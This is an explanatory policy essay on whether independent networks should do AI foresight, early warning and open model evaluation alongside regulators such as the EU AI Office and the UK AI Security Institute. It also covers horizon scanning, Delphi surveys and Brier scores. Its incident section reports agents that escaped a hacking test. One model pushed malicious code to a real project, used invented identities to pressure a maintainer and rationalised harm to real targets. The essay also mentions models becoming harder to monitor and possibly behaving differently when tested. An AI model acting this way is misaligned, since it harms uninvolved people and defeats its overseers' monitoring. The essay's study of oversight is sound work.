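# Independent networks for AI foresight and evaluation beside official regulators

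## What would an independent network do, and what do official bodies already do?

An independent network for AI foresight and evaluation is a proposed kind of body, outside both government and the AI industry, that would study what AI models may soon be able to do, warn early of danger, and publicly test the most powerful models. Its members would be academics, civil society groups and technical experts, coordinated by a small permanent secretariat. It would work alongside an AI office, the general name for a government body that supervises or tests AI models.

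The European Union is the most complete setting for examining the idea of an independent network. Under the EU's 2024 AI Act, the European Commission runs an AI Office with binding powers over the companies that develop the largest models. Two groups of outside advisers, a Scientific Panel of 60 experts and an Advisory Forum of 174 members, have served alongside it since June 2026. Britain and the United States have government institutes that test models, and outside evaluators of several kinds do similar work. Others therefore already do much of what an independent network might do, at least in part.

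### Foresight, early warning and open evaluation

Foresight is the organised study of what may happen. People who do it scan research and the news for signs of change, put probabilities on future events, survey experts, and write scenarios that trace how one development could lead to another. A regulator might want to know how many models will soon be large enough to fall under its strictest rules. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that observers expected tens of models to cross the EU's threshold within months. An AI office with a fixed number of staff can plan around such an estimate if it receives it early enough.

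Early warning involves repeatedly measuring a list of indicators and alerting a person or body able to act. One candidate indicator is monitorability, which is how well people or their software can follow what a model is doing, for example by reading the reasoning it writes out before it acts. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026 about reports that new models were becoming technically harder to monitor. The Scientific Panel had already discussed monitorability, as well as incidents in which companies had lost control of their models, at a special meeting on 9 October listed by the European Commission. The panel discussed those incidents after they happened. A decline in monitorability is closer to what early warning is for, because someone could detect it before it contributed to any harm.

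An evaluation is a structured test of a model. Testers may measure what the model can do, such as break into a computer network, or what it tends to do without being asked. They may also test whether users can get around its safeguards, which are the training and filters a developer adds to block harmful uses. In an open evaluation, the testers publish their questions, methods and results as far as safety and confidentiality allow. Publishing a full set of hacking tasks with solutions, for example, would help attackers, and a developer could train its next model on published questions, which would make the test unreliable.

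Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, has published a comparison of the hacking abilities of open-weight models, which anyone can download, and closed models, which stay on their developers' servers. Two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. This gap is a starting point for estimating how long a new hacking ability remains limited to a few companies.

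### Which models count as high-impact

The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems, which are finished products and services, and for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which developers build into many systems. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) gives OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 as examples of these models. The Act places the heaviest duties on providers of a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", or high-impact model for short. A provider is whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market.

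The legal definition of systemic risk appears in *Article 68*, artificialintelligenceact.eu's annotated copy of that part of the law. The risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. It must also have a significant effect on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must be able to spread at scale through the chain of companies that build on the model. Article 3 of the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, so the standard changes as the technology advances.

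The classification rule itself is in the European Commission's *Article 51*, the online text of the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, after the latest amendments. A model qualifies in either of two ways:

- It has high-impact capabilities, which assessors establish with appropriate technical tools and methods, including indicators and benchmarks (standard sets of test questions).
- The Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, a formal warning from the Scientific Panel.

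Testing every model for high-impact capabilities would be slow, so Article 51 also contains a shortcut. The law presumes that a model has them when the total computation used to train it exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. Engineers often estimate training computation as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (the word fragments it learns from). A model with 300 billion parameters and 6 trillion training tokens comes to 6 × (3 × 10¹¹) × (6 × 10¹²), or about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the line.

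The main advantage of this number is that a developer can work it out before training begins. But it is only a rough proxy for danger, and the law allows for error in both directions. A provider whose model passes the threshold may contest the presumption, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. These include the number of registered users, the number of parameters, and the quality or size of the training data, as listed in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*.

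The threshold reflects the technology of 2023. Bertuzzi reported that by April 2026 experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the figure when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but the text in force after the July amendments still sets it at 10²⁵.

Once a model has the classification, its provider must evaluate it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and tampering.

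### The European Union's bodies

The European Commission created the AI Office through its *Commission Decision Establishing the European AI Office* of 24 January 2024. The Office is part of the Commission, not a separate legal entity, and references to it in the AI Act mean the Commission. Marcelin explains that national authorities enforce most of the rules on AI systems, but the Office alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models. According to the Commission, the Office can evaluate models, demand information, impose sanctions and require providers to take measures.

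The European Commission's AI Office had more than 140 staff in 2026, over 40 of them in the AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds. Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen gave those figures in a parliamentary reply, reported in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. She added that from August 2026 companies would have to comply with the Office's requests for information and, where necessary, for access to models. The July amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, further widened the Office's enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

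The Office soon had occasion to use its new powers. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described an EU investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) that had hacked outside organisations. It was unclear whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes from a testing environment.

The European Artificial Intelligence Board is one of three other bodies that advise. Under the European Commission's *Article 65*, each member state sends one representative for a three-year term, and the AI Office provides the secretariat and attends without a vote. Article 66 requires the Board to advise and assist the Commission and the member states so that they apply the Act consistently. The Board therefore coordinates national authorities, shares expertise among them and comments on draft guidelines.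 At its tenth meeting, on 18 November 2026, participants also took stock of AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026). This kind of review is close to foresight, but it covers recent developments and does not forecast future ones.

The Scientific Panel is the body with the most technical knowledge outside the AI Office itself. Its legal basis is Article 68 of the Act together with Implementing Regulation 2025/454, which lays down the detailed arrangements. The Commission appointed its 60 experts on 1 June 2026 for renewable terms of two years. They serve in a personal capacity, most of them work in universities, and all must be independent of AI providers. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the Panel. Article 68 gives it these main tasks:

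- alert the AI Office to possible systemic risks at EU level
- help develop methods and tools, including benchmarks, for evaluating general-purpose models
- advise on which models to classify as high-impact
- support national market surveillance authorities, which check AI products already on sale, when those authorities ask for help

General forecasting is not on the list. The Panel also cannot order a company to do anything. If at least a third of its members agree, it can ask the Commission to demand information from a provider, but the AI Office may refuse, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Individual Panel experts may evaluate models, but only as part of the Commission's use of its own powers.

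In its first six months, the Panel mostly supported enforcement. Its members contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies had to account for every time a model had breached containment, state whether the incidents affected the EU, and explain what they had since changed. On 23 November the Panel met in person for the first time and began to scope work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The AI Office also invited members to suggest their own topics to discuss with its staff.

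The Advisory Forum has a wider membership than the Panel and a looser role. The European Commission reports that it chose the Forum's 174 members from more than 700 applicants across industry, civil society and academia, and appointed them on the same day as the Panel, also for two years. Five organisations sit on it permanently, including the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency and its cybersecurity agency, ENISA. Companies hold seats by design, so the Forum as a whole is not independent of the industry. The law requires a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests. Under the European Commission's *Article 67*, the Forum prepares opinions and recommendations when the Board or the Commission requests them, and the article does not mention opinions on the Forum's own initiative. The Forum has somewhat firmer influence on technical standards, because the Commission must consult it when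 preparing requests for new ones, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026). At their second meeting, on 16 November, members elected two co-chairs, one for commercial interests and one for non-commercial interests, and discussed AI companions and AI agents as possible subjects for advice.

Of these four bodies, then, only the AI Office can compel the provider of a general-purpose model to do anything.

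### The British and American institutes

The AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its staff test advanced models, study ways to reduce their risks and publish many of the results, including a report on trends in frontier AI, meaning the most capable current models. It is not a regulator, and companies give it access through agreements such as its research memorandum with Google DeepMind. Its position inside government gives it direct access to ministers. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), by its two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, is dated 29 November, and the government published it the next day. Taylor's *The UK's AI Security Institute* (2026) described the organisation as being on "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew louder.

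The American counterpart belongs to the Department of Commerce. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and by November 2026 was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its job is to assess the safety of new AI products. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that it is tiny, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), CAISSI's officials had also recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had still not released it in September.

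Some federal testing continues under another name. In July, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's measurement agency, launched the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that uses exclusive data to grade how models perform in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

In November 2024, nine countries and the EU launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which links institutes of this kind. A year later, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They compare testing methods and have run joint tests of models. The members are government bodies, so this is not a network of independent experts.

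### Outside evaluators

Organisations outside government also test models, and the AI Act gives them a place. Providers of high-impact models must assess and reduce systemic risks under Article 55, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that providers can follow to show compliance, specifies how external evaluators come into that work. Four main kinds exist:

- Nonprofit: METR, in California, measures how long a software task AI agents can complete without human help.
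- University: Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models runs HELM, a public comparison of language models on a common set of tests.
- Commercial: Irregular, a security company, tests the hacking abilities of models for the firms that develop them.
- Civil society: AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin campaign group, worked with the organisation AI Forensics in 2023 to question Microsoft's Bing chatbot about Swiss and German elections, and found factual errors in about a third of the answers.

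The groups differ in which models they can test. A campaign group or a university can question a public chatbot without permission, but testing an unreleased model requires the developer's consent. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims "still rely entirely" on companies' own evaluations or on assessors they have selected. "Entirely" is too strong, since the British institute has published its own tests, but the complaint accurately describes much private assessment.

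The AI Office has begun to set expectations for external evaluators. At a workshop in July 2026, its staff presented a proposed scoring system to experts from 19 organisations, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The system would score evaluators on their expertise and on their independence from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. Another workshop, due in January 2027, will cover embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with long-term access to a company similar to an employee's. The Commission's *Call for participants* refers applicants to principles written by the evaluation organisation Apollo Research.

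Some organizations specialize in forecasting, such as the nonprofit research group Epoch AI, which publishes estimates of growth in computing power and model capabilities. No government has given these groups a formal duty to warn it.

### Who performs each function in late 2026

In the table, "Empty" means that a body has no formal task for that function and publishes nothing on it regularly. Several other entries cover only part of a function.

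| Body | Foresight | Early warning | Open evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Reviews of recent capabilities and incidents | Gathers incident information; receives qualified alerts | Can evaluate models, with no general duty to publish results |
| European AI Board | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Scientific Panel | Empty | Can send qualified alerts to the AI Office | Helps develop methods; runs no tests of its own |
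| Advisory Forum | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| UK AI Security Institute | Report on trends in frontier AI | Direct line to ministers | Publishes results of some tests |
| US CAISSI | Empty | Informal reports to a White House office | Empty since it stopped publishing |
| International network of institutes | Empty | Empty | Some joint tests |
| Outside evaluators and research groups | Forecasts by specialist groups, without an official mandate | Empty | Publish some results, within the limits of their access |

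## Why put an independent body beside an AI office at all?

A government could fill most gaps in foresight, early warning and open evaluation by giving its AI office more money and a wider remit. The case for a separate body therefore depends on work that an office does badly because of its position, or that only an outsider can do.

### Staff and speed

The plainest argument is that the official regulator may have too few people. The EU's AI Office has over 40 people in its safety unit, for what may soon be tens of high-impact models. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) adds that companies increasingly use AI to build AI, and may come to do so faster than anyone can check the results.

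*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that private auditors, some commercial and some nonprofit, use confidential information to verify developers' safety and security claims, much as accountants examine company finances. One advantage, it argues, is that society would not have to rely entirely on governments for the necessary expertise, capacity and agility. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that oversees the auditors of listed companies, would write standards and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Governments would have final approval of the standards.

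Because of the word "entirely", this is an argument against having only government testers. It does not show that governments can't do most of the testing. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) put seven models through 122 attempts at hacking challenges in a single exercise in July 2026, so a well-staffed public body can do demanding work. The proposal also leads more directly to a market of paid auditors than to a public-interest network. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

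An independent network can promise extra staff more easily than speed. The Scientific Panel began work about two years after the AI Act became law, and a new network would also need time to hire a secretariat, agree its rules and negotiate access to models. Its advantage is that, once running, it could bring in a virologist or a network engineer for a few weeks, which is difficult with permanent government posts.

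### Mixed loyalties and other people's agendas

An office may also hesitate for reasons unrelated to staffing. The Commission encourages Europe's AI industry as well as supervising it, and the American institute, CAISI, has "Innovation" in its name. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that governments depend on the companies they regulate for their own operations and, in some cases, for investments and taxes. Ministers who want a developer to build a data centre in their country may not welcome a finding that its leading model is unsafe.

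A separate problem is that AISI depends on companies' goodwill. It gets access to advanced models under voluntary agreements with developers, as Calcalistech notes, so a company that disliked a report could refuse to supply its next model. In 2026, however, AISI published an account naming both Anthropic and OpenAI a week after it discovered that their models had misbehaved in its tests. One frank report cannot rule out omissions elsewhere, but it is evidence that a body without legal powers will not always protect its suppliers.

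An independent body would usually have less access to models than an AI office. The EU's AI Office can now demand access, while outsiders still have to ask. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for the nonprofit evaluator METR, discloses that Anthropic could veto publication or redact any passage. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions, but they worked only from the company's internal report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". They expected better terms in future. In September, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent access equal to an employee's, and Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same step, but companies can withdraw such promises. Unless the law gives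 a network rights of its own or lets the office share some of its powers, independence from government leaves the network more reliant on the industry's goodwill.

The argument about agendas applies to advisers already inside the system. The Scientific Panel has so far mostly supported the AI Office's enforcement, and the Advisory Forum gives opinions on request. A Panel member can raise a concern about a risk that the Office is not pursuing, but the Panel cannot run its own tests to find out whether the concern is justified.

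The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, an official adviser to the Commission, can start work on its own initiative. The team that gathers evidence for it published its first horizon scan in October 2026. The Commission could give the Scientific Panel similar freedom without creating a new body.

### The joint statement of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 the ethics group and the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, which advises the Commission on all fields of science, published a joint statement on AI. The Commission's news page called this unusual, according to DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026). The advisers recommended keeping the existing rules strong, letting riskier uses of AI advance more slowly than safer ones, developing an independent ability to test models, and creating a safety system that keeps learning.

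In the abstract of the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, the advisers say they want Europe to become better at testing and governing AI without relying on developers or "non-European actors". They write that this requires more scientific and technical expertise, stronger evaluation infrastructure and fewer strategic dependencies. They also call for continuous monitoring, incident reporting, and learning from failures and near misses.

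This is strong support for more testing capacity in Europe, but not for giving it to a particular institution. In the abstract, independence means independence from developers and foreign actors, not from European governments. The abstract does not specify the new capacity's size, its source of funding or the institution that should hold it. Either a much larger AI Office or a network of universities and nonprofits would fit the recommendation.

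### Public trust and AI observatories

People may trust an outsider's assessment of a model more than one from a ministry with an industrial strategy. HIIG's *Algorithms under scrunity*, an essay from a Berlin research institute on the internet and society, develops a related idea, AI observatories, which are independent institutions where researchers, civil society groups, policymakers and affected communities track how AI works in practice. The essay describes them as democratic infrastructure. Like courts or a free press, they would be valuable mainly because they let citizens see and contest decisions that affect them, and less because of any single finding.

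One of its examples is SyRI, a system that the Dutch government used to detect welfare fraud. SyRI disproportionately targeted poor neighbourhoods and migrant communities, and was used for years before a court ruled that it violated human rights. The essay argues that an observatory could have documented the pattern earlier. It might have done so if it had obtained the data, which is why the essay also calls on governments to make developers and deployers hand data over. Several of the observatories it lists, including those of the OECD and the European Commission, belong to governments or intergovernmental bodies, so they provide little evidence of what full independence would add. Its cases also concern welfare, hiring and credit systems already in use. An observatory of this kind would be better suited to studying harm after release than to testing an unreleased model for hacking ability.

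The idea that the public would trust such a body more is still an untested assumption. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the United Nations for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues that scientific advisory institutions need both credibility with scientists and legitimacy with governments, and lose authority when they fail to balance the two. Independence helps with credibility, but it does not make governments more likely to listen.

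### Who checks the official testers?

Government testers can make serious mistakes, as an AISI test in July 2026 showed. The institute asked AI agents to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. It left the internet connection on and the developers' cyber safeguards off so that it could measure the models' full ability. Between 25 and 28 July, some of the agents went beyond the simulation and acted against real people and organisations. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

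AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, counted 19 such actions in 10 of the 122 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, and its staff stopped every run within an hour of raising the alarm. But the alarm came from general security monitoring, because nobody had built a system to watch the test as it ran. The institute also admitted that it had misconfigured some tasks, so that they falsely appeared to the agent to be impossible within the rules, and that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved.

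In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, dated 31 August 2026, Anthropic attributed this incident and three others to a failure of operational security and to two faults in its models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. On 23 October it published a fuller study, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, which called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

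The institute released its own investigation the same day, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers reran the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar tendencies.

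Outside experts disagreed about how badly the institute had behaved. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said, "You just don't test without monitoring." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice", though he too thought it should have had dedicated monitoring. The institute declined the magazine's requests for an interview.

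The two detailed accounts of the incident come from the institute that set up the test and the company that trained the model. Both were candid about their own failings, but each had a reputation to protect. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because the models were aware of being tested. The answer matters to anyone deciding whether to trust those models, and an outside body with the full records could investigate without a stake in the result. Both organisations evidently saw the need for an outsider, since each announced plans for an independent review by METR. In early August the institute and METR were still settling the scope of their review, whereas a standing body could have agreed its terms of access in advance. But a government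 could get much the same benefit from a permanent contract with METR or from a separate public inspector.

### Objections and replies

Skilled evaluators are scarce, and a new employer would spread them more thinly. In the second half of 2026, for example, the nonprofit METR reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report while Anthropic and the British institute were both planning to use METR for incident reviews. Brundage and colleagues say that one of the most urgent challenges for their own plan is increasing the supply of auditors quickly without lowering quality. But a network could use people whom an office cannot hire, such as professors who will give twenty days a year but will not leave their universities. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that several organisations could form a consortium when none has enough expertise alone. Such arrangements work well for forecasting and designing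 tests, but less well for running tests, which takes engineers who are there every day.

A network would also have no legal power. Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as the ability to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision and stop it in time, with accountability for failing to do so. By that definition outside evaluators have very little control, because they can look for problems and warn about them but can't stop them. The best reply is that the network would sit beside an office that does have such powers, and would supply it with evidence and public pressure to use them. This wouldn't work if the office could ignore warnings without consequences. Rosenbacke and colleagues also note that banking supervision began as an agreement among the banks under supervision and became binding only later.

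A more concrete worry is security, since each additional group with access to a dangerous model, or to the results of tests on it, could cause leaks or accidents. For example, Anthropic searched its records for cases in which Claude had reached real systems during hacking tests and found four, all in evaluations built by the same outside partner, whose misconfigured environment was connected to the open internet. Defenders of a network can answer that the British government's institute made a comparable mistake, so the remedy is common security standards for all testers. They can add that much of a network's work, including forecasting and tests of public models, needs no secret access. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to part of an audit team, on company premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

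Two bodies will sometimes give conflicting messages. If the network called a model dangerous and the office called it acceptable, the developer and campaigners would each quote the body that agreed with them, and the public might stop listening to either. But experts already disagree in public, as Martin and Hobbhahn did, and keeping one body quiet would not make the evidence any clearer. Disagreement is useful when both bodies publish their methods, because readers can then see whether the bodies differ over facts or over how much risk to accept. It does the most damage in an emergency, when people need a single instruction, so the office should then speak for both. Agreed procedures would also limit duplicated work.

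Voters cannot remove the members of an independent network. HIIG's essay concedes that observatories lack a direct democratic mandate, and that critics can call their authority technocratic or elitist. The usual answer is that the network would only advise, and officials who answer to elected politicians would make the decisions. This is largely persuasive for a network that publishes test results. It is less persuasive as the network gains influence over which models reach the market, or begins to judge how much risk society should accept, which is a political question. Companies or governments might also capture a network, more easily if its budget is small.

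### When a larger office would be the better choice

The remaining objection is that a government could spend the same money on its existing office. A larger office would have legal access to models, secure premises and a clear line of responsibility, and nobody would need to negotiate the creation of a new institution. It could also learn from its errors. Two months after the July incident, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues tested OpenAI's models for the same behaviour at the British institute. This time other AI models simulated every tool the agents used, so no attack could reach a real system. Their paper, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), found that GPT-6 Astra attempted such attacks more often than its predecessors.

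Enlarging the office is the better choice if the main shortage is in hands-on testing of unreleased models. That work requires legal access and full-time engineers, and an office can provide both more easily than a network can. Enlarging the office is also better if qualified people are so few that a network would have to recruit them from the office, or if the danger is too close for a government to wait two years for a new body to become useful.

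The other conditions concern the office's freedom. Its testers would need to be separate from the officials who promote the AI industry, and able to publish results without a minister's approval. The advisory panel would need the right to choose its own questions and the means to investigate them. Someone outside the office would have to review its serious failures, perhaps under a standing contract. A government that accepted all of these conditions would remove most of the reasons for creating a network. It would have to put the guarantees in law, because an office's practices can change with its political leadership. CAISSI has stopped publishing its research, and a larger staff would not by itself reverse that.

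## How could the network look ahead, and how accurate would it be?

The network could draw on five established foresight methods: horizon scanning, Delphi surveys, probability forecasts, trend extrapolation and scenarios. Of these, probability forecasts and trend extrapolation can build a measurable record of accuracy, but their record on AI is short and mixed.

### Horizon scanning

Horizon scanning is a search for developments that are not yet on anyone's agenda. Scanners collect possible signs of change from a wide range of research papers, news and social media. They discard the trivial signs, judge the rest against fixed criteria and write short briefs for the people who may need to act. The result is a list of topics to watch, without probabilities.

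EU law requires the bloc's food safety agency, EFSA, to look ahead for emerging risks. *EFSA Horizon Scanning* (Bottex and Maggiore, 2026) traces the duty to a 2002 regulation and describes a network of 28 participating countries that meets twice a year to exchange signals of emerging risk. According to EFSA's *Horizon Scanning Report* (2026), a signal is worth raising if EFSA's work programme and existing regulation do not cover it, if EFSA would have to build new capacity to deal with it, or if it could challenge the agency's regulatory duties. A scan by AI specialists alone might have missed one signal under analysis in June 2026, AI-designed proteins in food and animal feed, which can evade biosecurity screening software.

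Scans are hard to evaluate because a long list will nearly always include something that later matters. Scanners can therefore claim success without having given anyone useful warning. A shorter list is easier to act on, but it depends more on who chooses the signals. In the tenth issue of ESPAS's *Horizon Scanning*, a joint project of the EU institutions, policymakers picked three of 15 signals as potentially the most important.

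The October 2026 scan for the EU's ethics group came from a project called SAEGE. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, the planned system combines web scraping, text mapping and analysis of social media trends to produce early alerts and briefs. Each entry states why the issue matters ethically, whom it affects, which policymakers it concerns and how soon it may arrive. For example, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Advances and risks in mirror life research* covers organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules, which immune systems might not recognise. It rates the timeframe as long-term but argues that policymakers should discuss stopping points now.

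On 15 October the ethics group issued its own statement on SAEGE's horizon scanning. In the EU, SAEGE supplies analysis and the group makes recommendations, so an entry in the scan does not commit the group to any advice. SAEGE (2026) catalogued the scan under topics that include mirror life, technology sovereignty, rural development and digitalisation, but not AI. The group had published separate advice on AI and neurotechnology in September, and a scan of all science and technology can cover few topics. An AI office would still need its own scan of the field, repeated far more often.

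### Delphi surveys

A Delphi survey puts questions to a panel of experts in repeated rounds. The experts answer anonymously and give their reasons. The organiser then sends everyone a summary of the answers and arguments, and the experts answer again, revising their views if the arguments persuade them. Anonymity makes it harder for one eminent expert to sway the rest. The usual aim is consensus, and the main danger is that experts may move towards the middle without being persuaded. A variant called the Policy Delphi instead tries to find out where experts disagree and why.

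Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues ran a two-round Policy Delphi on European AI governance in mid-2024 (*Governing rapid technological change*, 2025). They invited 203 people, and 22 answered the first round and 19 the second. Twelve answered both, so 29 experts took part, mostly academics, policymakers and staff of think tanks and NGOs. Only two people from industry took part in the first round and one in the second.

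The panel agreed most strongly about the limits of government. In the first round, 81% thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years. In the second round, 80% rejected continued reliance on industry self-regulation, and 84% said resources for the AI Office and national authorities were important to keeping the rules up to date. Some respondents added that the Office needed a mandate for foresight and horizon scanning. The experts also tended to doubt that the outcomes they wanted would happen. For example, 86% considered robust global governance of AI by the end of the decade desirable, but only 28% considered it likely.

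They split over whether the EU should regulate chips and computing power directly. The 58% who agreed fell just short of the 60% that the researchers required for even a low level of consensus. They also disagreed about whether other countries would copy the EU's rules and whether international cooperation should concentrate on the most advanced models.

Ojanen and colleagues warn that their results may not apply outside the EU or to the general public, and that the shortage of industry respondents may have inflated support for formal regulation. Numerical ratings also hid differences that appeared only in the written comments. The study cannot show whether Delphi feedback improved anyone's judgement, because the researchers did not send the panel the full first-round results and admitted new members in the second round. Most of its predictions were also impossible to score. One was that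 governments would "severely" restrict large models "in the next few years", and people could argue indefinitely about whether that had happened.

### Probability forecasts and the Brier score

A forecast that others can check needs a date, an exact condition and a named source that will settle the answer. Forecasters usually start from a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened, then adjust it for the current case and state a probability. An organiser combines their probabilities, often by taking the median, and invites updates as news arrives. After the date, the organiser records what happened and scores each forecaster.

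The most common score for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the average squared distance between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here N is the number of questions, p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way, so a confident forecast that turns out wrong scores worse than an even-odds one.

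The score also rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes the probability is q but reports p, their expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². This is lowest when p equals q, so reporting a higher or lower probability than they believe makes their expected score worse.

Luck strongly affects scores when there are few questions. A forecaster who gives a probability of 0.7 every time, and is right 70% of the time, will have an average Brier score of 0.21 (lower is better), only 0.04 better than someone who always says 0.5. That advantage reaches twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out chance, after about 84 independent questions. A network that scored itself on ten questions a year would learn very little about its accuracy.

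### How accurate have experts been about AI?

The largest relevant test is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, held between June and October 2022. It brought together 80 specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and 89 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of accurate prediction. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored both groups on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found them about equally accurate overall.

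Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than specialists. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results that occurred, and specialists 24.6%. One of those results was AI's gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had put the chance of this happening by 2025 at 2.3% and specialists at 8.6%, for Brier scores of about 0.95 and 0.84. These are serious misses, but all four questions concern the same wave of progress, so they provide much less evidence than four independent tests would. The results are a reason to include AI specialists on a forecasting panel, but they don't prove that specialists will always do better.

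Accuracy over three years may also be a poor predictor of accuracy over ten. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* says the tournament's 2030 questions will help show how the two are related.

The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public roughly every month for three years. It began in November 2025 with 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy. The fourth round covered how much AI would speed up AI research, which is close to what an AI office would want to know. Nobody can yet score the panel's forecasts for 2030 and beyond.

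Survey results can mislead, as happened with LEAP. One question described slow, moderate and rapid progress, and asked forecasters what share of panelists would choose each description as the best match at the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported the average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as the probability that rapid progress would happen. But the predicted share of panelists can differ from the probability. A forecaster who is 60% sure of rapid progress might expect 90% of the panel to recognise it if it came, or might expect the panel to split. The institute revised its report after critics pointed out the error, according to comments under its *Introducing LEAP*.

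A second dispute concerned the summary of LEAP's fifth round, in February 2026, which covered when AI would beat superforecasters on a forecasting benchmark. Good Judgment, the company that organises many superforecasters, objected to the word "bullish" in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* and said that the full report was very different from the summary. Publishing every forecast, not only a headline figure, lets readers check such claims.

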